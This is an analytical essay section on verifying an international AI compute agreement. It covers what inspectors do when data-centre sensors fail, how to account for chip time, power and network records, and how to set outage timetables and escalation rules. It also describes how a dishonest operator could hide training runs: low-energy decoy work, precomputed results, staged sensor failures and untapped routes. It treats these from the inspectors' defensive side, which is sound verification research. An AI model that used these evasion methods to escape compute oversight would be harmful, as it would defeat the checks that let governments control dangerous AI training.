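*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that existing hardware is enough to verify some agreements, but others need major investment in new equipment. A pilot could therefore begin with cameras, seals, meters and commercial taps. Cankaya suggests starting with a data centre that only runs finished models, which is easier to monitor because less of the important traffic passes between distant chips.

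A pilot of 500 sensors running for six months would provide 3,000 unit-months of data. If none failed, the inspectors could be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate was below 0.1 per cent a month. If the true rate is one failure per 170 unit-months, the pilot should produce about 18 failures, which would narrow the estimate for 10,000 sensors to between 36 and 95 failures a month. These figures treat all the sensors as one type, and a separate estimate for each type would need a larger or longer pilot.

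The same pilot would show which of the two assumed false-alarm rates is closer to the real one, since the lower rate would produce about 10 false alerts and the higher rate 180. Staff would need to decide in advance what counts as one event, because a single fault can produce many identical error messages. Cui and colleagues, for example, merged identical messages from the same GPU that came within five seconds of each other.

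The operator would have to share its repair records so inspectors could find out how many seal openings, chip replacements and unusual power readings had an innocent explanation. Measuring missed violations requires a different test, in which a team deliberately removes chips, bypasses taps and runs undeclared work. Baker and colleagues list pilots and adversarial tests of this kind among the work still to be done.

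A pilot in a settled data centre would probably give results that are too favourable for a new one. *SIGMA* (2025) describes a cluster of around 2,000 accelerators of a new type, where availability rose over about half a year from 86.3 per cent in the first month to 98.3 per cent in the last. Repairs depended mainly on when outside technicians could service the accelerators. Inspectors who counted seal openings only in the final month would have missed the period with the most repairs.

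## Rules for sensor gaps and alerts in an AI compute agreement

After a sensor outage at a spent fuel pond, inspectors can recount the fuel. In an AI data centre, they can check that the chips are still in their racks, but the chips look the same whether they spent the outage idle, serving customers or training a forbidden model.

An AI agreement therefore needs rules for what happens when a sensor stops. The rules would mainly cover recording outages, because inspectors can still collect the stored data after a transmission outage like those in Ukraine.

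### What can replace a recount

A computation uses electricity, usually sends data over a network, and leaves the operator with logs and results. Each of these traces shows only part of what happened, and the operator controls most of them.

The operator's logs list which jobs ran on which chips and when, along with the code, the data and regular snapshots of each model, called checkpoints. If the logs are complete and accurate, they can account for all the chips' time. The operator can show that it has not rewritten them by sending inspectors a hash of the logs every hour, because any later change to the logs would change the hash. The hashes would not reveal entries that were false from the start. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes extra processors that would issue "receipts" showing what data the chips processed and how. Inspectors would then depend less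 on the operator's word, but the data centre would need the new hardware, and the operator would lose some privacy if people could read the detailed receipts.

Baker and colleagues suggest that operators could keep sensitive data for perhaps a few days if nothing looks wrong. But if nobody notices an outage for two weeks, the operator may have legitimately deleted the relevant logs. An outage should therefore suspend deletion automatically, and operators should keep logs for longer than an outage could go unnoticed. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing the data from AI use is cheap, at about 0.01 per cent of the cost of processing it.

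Inspectors can also re-run random pieces of the declared work. For training, they start from one checkpoint and see whether they arrive at the next. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a protocol that divides the work into blocks, so several computers can check different blocks at once. It allows small numerical differences, because hardware does not always round numbers in the same way. Cankaya gives the formula for the sample:

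chance of finding at least one false piece = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Here p is the share of pieces that are false and n is the number checked. If 3,000 randomly chosen pieces all match, inspectors can be 95 per cent confident that no more than 0.1 per cent of all pieces are false. The number of checks needed is the same for a data centre of any size, although 0.1 per cent is more computation in a larger one.

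A clean result shows that the declared work is real, but does not rule out undeclared work. Operators can also cheat on the test. Baker and colleagues describe training code that copies in results the operator calculated earlier, and operators who claim to have run the same job more often than they did. An operator could also do a job before the outage and declare it as work done during the outage, which would free the chips for something else. Inspectors can prevent this by sending a new random number every hour and requiring the job to use it, so the results cannot be older than the number.

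Re-running work requires the model and its data, which are often the operator's most valuable secrets. Baker and colleagues propose a "trusted cluster", where inspectors supply and secure the computers while the operator controls what information leaves the room. The protocol in *Trusting What You Cannot See* uses a protected area inside a processor instead. Cankaya considers this unsuitable for rival states because both would have to trust the companies that made the processor.

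Power records show how much energy the chips used, but the energy per operation varies widely. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured a 25-fold range on an NVIDIA A100 accelerator, from 8-bit arithmetic on zeros to 32-bit arithmetic on numbers chosen to use a lot of energy. A cheat can run the declared work on numbers that need little energy and use the energy saved for hidden work. When the researchers compared honest and cheating runs with the same total energy, the cheating runs included hidden work equal to as much as 41 per cent of the chip's peak capacity. Their theoretical upper limit is 116 per cent, which exceeds 100 because they measure capacity in 16-bit operations and the chip can do 8-bit operations twice as fast.

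These results come from one type of chip, and Kimpson and colleagues have no formula for a whole data centre. Inspectors could learn more from power records if they knew what ordinary work looks like. *Summary* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), suggests giving inspectors temporary access to sample workloads so they can learn which patterns of power use and network activity are innocent. They would have to learn this before an outage.

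An independent network record can show whether the results of hidden work left the building. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes hashing taps on every wire between the cluster and the outside world. According to MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), taps have to intercept all or almost all communication to be effective, so if only one of several links still has a working tap, its record proves little. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* also reports that workshop participants found a possible conflict with Security Level 5, a demanding security standard, over encrypted network traffic.

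Counting the chips is the nearest equivalent to counting fuel, and it reveals the least about the operator's business. Scher and Thiergart propose joint monitoring of the entrances that chips pass through, based on arrangements in START, a nuclear arms treaty between Washington and Moscow. They think a data centre's existing fences and cameras are likely to be enough. If the serial numbers are genuine, a count after an outage shows that nobody took chips to a secret site. It also gives an upper limit on hidden computation during the outage, because each chip can do only so much in that time.

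### Keeping gaps rare and short

None of these substitutes is as good as a recount, so it makes sense to spend more on preventing gaps. The most useful precaution is to give each part of the site two sensors with separate power supplies and data links. Cankaya also suggests building each tap from several simple devices, made by different suppliers, that check one another's results. The operator has to make room for the extra equipment and cables, and any of the added devices could leak secrets. To guard against leaks, Cankaya proposes optical splitters that let the operator see everything a tap sends and recalculate the hashes.

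Taps need little local storage to keep recording while their reporting connection is down. A tap on a fully used 100-gigabit link that stores one 32-byte hash per megabyte of traffic would need about 3.5 terabytes for 100 days, which fits on an ordinary drive. Storing the hashes adds little confidentiality risk because they do not reveal the traffic. The operator's task is more expensive because it must keep or be able to reproduce the hashed traffic, which could exceed a petabyte a day.

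A repair deadline, such as 24 hours, limits how long a gap can last, but it also requires the operator to admit technicians at night and at weekends. These technicians may work for a rival state, and every visit gives them a chance to look around. Cameras and escorts reduce this risk, but escorts take time to arrange. The agreement should extend the deadline if the inspectors' technicians arrive late.

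With spare parts on site, technicians can meet the deadline without waiting for customs. At the higher failure rate estimated earlier, 59 a month among 10,000 sensors, a stock of 75 would last a month about 98 per cent of the time. The operator has to store the spares securely, because either side could tamper with them. The operator will also want to check them for hidden spying functions. It could take apart a random sample, while the inspectors choose at random which of the others to install.

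Both sides should examine failed devices together, as this is often the only way to tell a fault from sabotage. The operator has to provide a room and staff, and must leave the failed device alone until the inspectors arrive. A broken tap may still have some of the operator's traffic in its memory, so the examination should take place on site. The examination could also reveal to the operator how the inspectors' tamper detection works.

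The agreement can also limit what the chips do while monitoring is down, most strictly by requiring the operator to cut their power. This reveals nothing about the operator's work, but doing it to 10,000 accelerators for 36 hours would cost $720,000 at $2 per accelerator-hour, the price Baker and colleagues use in one of their estimates. Leaving the chips idle is cheaper but less secure, because idle power varies enough to hide some work. Kimpson and colleagues' figures imply that someone could use about 5 per cent of an idle chip's peak capacity without exceeding its normal idle power, assuming the hidden work uses as much energy per operation as the realistic AI work they tested.

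A milder limit would let the operator keep serving customers but restrict how fast groups of chips can exchange data. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports experiments showing that bandwidth limits can separate training from ordinary use. Inspectors would need to know only the amount and rate of traffic, which are much less sensitive than its content. The operator would lose some performance and could not train large models until monitoring resumed.

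These limits create a risk for the host. If a failed sensor can shut down a data centre, a rival state could build sensors that fail on command. The limits should therefore be mild in the first hours of an outage, and the inspecting side should pay compensation if the joint examination shows that its device was at fault.

### A meter and a tap fail for 36 hours

One of ten halls in a large data centre might hold 10,000 accelerators, with one power meter on its electricity supply and one network tap on its link to the rest of the site. If both devices stop recording from 22:00 on Friday to 10:00 on Sunday, the chips could do up to 360,000 accelerator-hours of work during the 36-hour gap. If each chip can do 5 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about half the peak speed of an NVIDIA H100, the total is up to 6.5 × 10^23 operations.

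How much this matters depends on the agreement's compute limit. A former US rule, which Kimpson and colleagues cite, required companies to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The gap could hide 0.65 per cent of that amount. If an agreement banned training runs above 10^24 operations, the same gap could hide 65 per cent of the limit.

Inspectors should find out why both devices failed. If each device fails once in 170 months on average, as cameras did in the IAEA's field test, the chance that the tap independently fails within 36 hours of the meter is about 1 in 3,400. A shared cause is far more likely. If both devices were on the same electrical circuit, a blown fuse could explain both failures. If they had separate power supplies and data links, inspectors should look harder for sabotage.

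Inspectors then check how much of the chips' time the declared work accounts for. The operator logged 216,000 accelerator-hours of customer requests and 144,000 of idle time. The inspectors re-run 3,000 random pieces of the declared work, each one accelerator-hour long, which takes 30 hours on a trusted cluster of 100 similar accelerators. All 3,000 match the operator's results, so the declared results are almost certainly real.

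The work may still have taken less time than the logs say. Baker and colleagues suggest this test:

accelerator-hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × best achievable efficiency)

According to the logs, the chips ran at 40 per cent of their peak speed. If inspectors assume the chips could have reached 50 per cent, they will calculate that the declared work needed only 172,800 hours. That leaves 187,200 hours unexplained, though inefficient software may account for 43,200 of them. Baker and colleagues recognise that this method can cause false alarms. They suggest basing the estimate on the speed operators can achieve in practice and helping them to reach it.

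The site's main electricity meter was still working, so inspectors can estimate the tenth hall's use by subtracting the readings of the other nine from the site's total. But if the halls use similar amounts of power, a 1 per cent error in the total is a 10 per cent error for that hall. Kimpson and colleagues find that, even with an accurate reading, re-running the declared work narrows the estimate of hidden work only if inspectors also know the chips' clock speed, which affects the energy per operation. They say no method of observing it is ready for use. Without the clock speed, the hidden work could still equal about 100 per cent of peak capacity, so the power record excludes nothing beyond what the time accounting already excludes.

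| What inspectors can establish | Most computation that could be hidden |
|---|---|
| Only the number of chips and the length of the gap | 6.5 × 10^23 operations |
| The declared work is real and needed at least 172,800 hours | 3.4 × 10^23 |
| Also accurate power use and clock speed, if hidden work had to be 16-bit | 3.0 × 10^23 |
| All of Kimpson and colleagues' conditions | 0.8 × 10^23 |

The last two rows apply the results for one A100 to a hall of newer chips, so they are only illustrations. The condition in the third row is reasonable for a large training run, because Kimpson and colleagues consider 8-bit training an unlikely route to an advanced model. The last row assumes that any hidden work used as much energy per operation as the AI work they tested, and that the chips were never cold and idle. With current methods, the inspectors would have to settle for the second row.

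Other records can show whether any hidden results reached someone outside the hall who could use them. The tap on the site's outside connection kept working, and a sample of its traffic contains only replies to customers. The taps on the other halls recorded no unexplained data arriving. Any hidden results are therefore probably still in the hall, unless they left by a route without a tap. Cankaya describes destroying such results by filling the chips' memory with random data, then testing random parts of it to confirm that nothing else is left. He estimates that this would take tens of minutes for working memory and hours for solid-state drives. The hall would have to stay disconnected until the wipe finished, and the operator would need an approved way to save its legitimate data.

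A limit on use would have achieved more than the accounting did. If the rules had required the operator to cut the hall's power after 12 hours, it could have hidden at most 120,000 accelerator-hours, or 2.2 × 10^23 operations. Inspectors could have confirmed the shutdown with a seal on the circuit breaker, even though the hall's meter was broken.

An agreement could handle the case with a timetable like this one:

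| Time since failure | Action |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | Both sides get an automatic notice and deletion of logs stops |
| 4 hours | The operator limits data exchange between groups of chips |
| 12 hours | The operator cuts power to the hall |
| 24 hours | The repair deadline passes and the operator must explain the delay |
| 7 days | Both sides finish examining the devices and comparing records |

The matter should go beyond technicians if the operator misses the repair deadline without a good reason, keeps the power on after 12 hours or cannot produce its logs. The same should happen if there are signs of tampering or a repeated re-run shows a mismatch. In this example the repair took 36 hours, so the operator would already have to explain itself.

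The agreement should also set a yearly allowance for unexplained computation, because someone could save a checkpoint at the end of one gap and continue training in the next. If the allowance were 10 per cent of the agreement's limit, a limit of 10^26 operations would permit 29 gaps like this one a year. With a limit of 10^24, a single gap would use more than three times the allowance and should lead to an investigation even if the devices seem to have failed innocently.

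### Accusing an honest host or excusing a dishonest one

Cankaya writes that monitoring deters a host less if the host knows it can pass off any anomaly as a malfunction, but that the agreement will soon collapse if inspectors treat every technical fault as a deliberate violation. He cites the mistaken intelligence about Iraqi weapons of mass destruction as a warning against escalating on ambiguous technical evidence.

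By the earlier estimates, a site with 10,000 sensors in pairs would have about 35 double failures a year, even with repairs within a day. Under a strict rule that every double failure leads to a formal accusation, an honest host would face one about every ten days. Diplomats would probably start ignoring these accusations, including any that were justified.

Lenient rules make it easy to hide a few deliberate failures among the accidental ones. A host that staged ten failures would raise the yearly total to about 45, which an honest site would reach or exceed in roughly 6 per cent of years. But the host would gain little if each pair of sensors covered only one rack of 72 accelerators. Ten gaps of 36 hours would then hide at most 25,920 accelerator-hours, about 7 per cent of what one gap covering a whole hall could hide. The rules should therefore depend on how much computation went unmonitored,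 because the number of failures is a poor measure of it.

Random laboratory examinations would make staged failures riskier. If inspectors sent one failed device in five for a full examination, and the laboratory recognised sabotage half the time, a host that staged ten failures would have a 65 per cent chance of getting caught at least once. Cankaya argues for random checks on the same principle. A state that wants to cheat secretly will hold back if the chance of detection, multiplied by what it would lose if caught, exceeds what it expects to gain by cheating.

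A reader commenting on *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute*, the online version of Cankaya's paper, objects that AI programs used as inspectors would produce many false positives. The reader argues that this would help a cheating host persuade the other side to disregard them. Cankaya accepts in the paper that these programs need a low false-positive rate and lists their resistance to deception as an open problem. Inspectors could partly address the objection by using the programs only to choose which records to check more closely, and by basing any accusation on evidence both sides can reproduce.

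Accidental hardware errors are easier to handle. Baker and colleagues suggest repeating a computation when the results differ greatly, because such errors are very rare. They cite studies that found up to about 30 memory errors per billion device-hours. The silent data corruption that interrupted Meta's training run, described earlier, works out at about 290 cases per billion accelerator-hours, roughly ten times as many. Even at that rate, the chance of one in a sample of 3,000 accelerator-hours is below 0.1 per cent, so a second run should settle nearly all such cases.

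Baker and colleagues suggest escalating in steps when doubt remains. Inspectors would first ask for clarification, ideally through a permanent commission of experts from both sides. They could then check the suspicious site more intensively, and later ask to see more of the operator's information than the agreement normally allows. In an extreme case, they could demand that the operator turn off some or all of its chips while they investigate. Baker and colleagues also propose partial penalties, or penalties applied with some probability, to deter a host from committing many small violations that are each too ambiguous to prove.

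Governments may be reluctant to start this process if it means accusing a powerful state or its allies. Under a proposal from Uppsala University (2026), anomalies in computing would trigger inspections automatically. According to the proposal, formal challenge inspections have historically gone unused when the violator had a great power as its patron. However, automatic triggers could send inspectors out for hundreds of harmless faults. Triggering inspections only above a threshold of unmonitored computation would prevent most of these visits. Automatic inspections are also less insulting to the host than inspections that follow an accusation.

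The threshold will be a political choice. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* recalls the 1963 nuclear test-ban talks, when the two sides disagreed about inspection numbers. Each number reflected how much uncertainty a government would accept, which seismologists could not have settled. The treaty signed later that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify. Negotiators on AI could face a similar choice between accepting some unexplained computation and leaving some activities out of the agreement.

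Cankaya's rules are stricter about missing data than about mismatched results. If the operator cannot produce the data behind a hash, it fails the check outright. If a re-run gives a different result, or the two sides' trusted computers produce conflicting results, an investigation follows. This is reasonable because the operator controls the storage and can keep several copies. However, a fire or software fault could destroy all of them, so the agreement should require copies in separate buildings and make an exception for disasters that inspectors can confirm.

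Inspectors could also misuse faults. Cankaya points out that an inspector's device could leak one bit of secret information with each deliberate failure, for example by failing if the answer to some question is yes. He therefore wants both sides to agree on a maximum fault rate, above which they would become suspicious.

He does not specify the details of an investigation, but says it must reliably determine whether the cause was technical error or malice. The IAEA's unresolved case at Karaj suggests that this will not always be possible, so an AI agreement needs a rule for cases that stay unexplained. One option is to reduce the host's yearly allowance by the maximum amount of computation that could have been hidden, without assigning blame. This would sometimes take allowance from an honest host that had bad luck, but it would prevent a dishonest host from gaining extra computing time by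 making the cause impossible to find.
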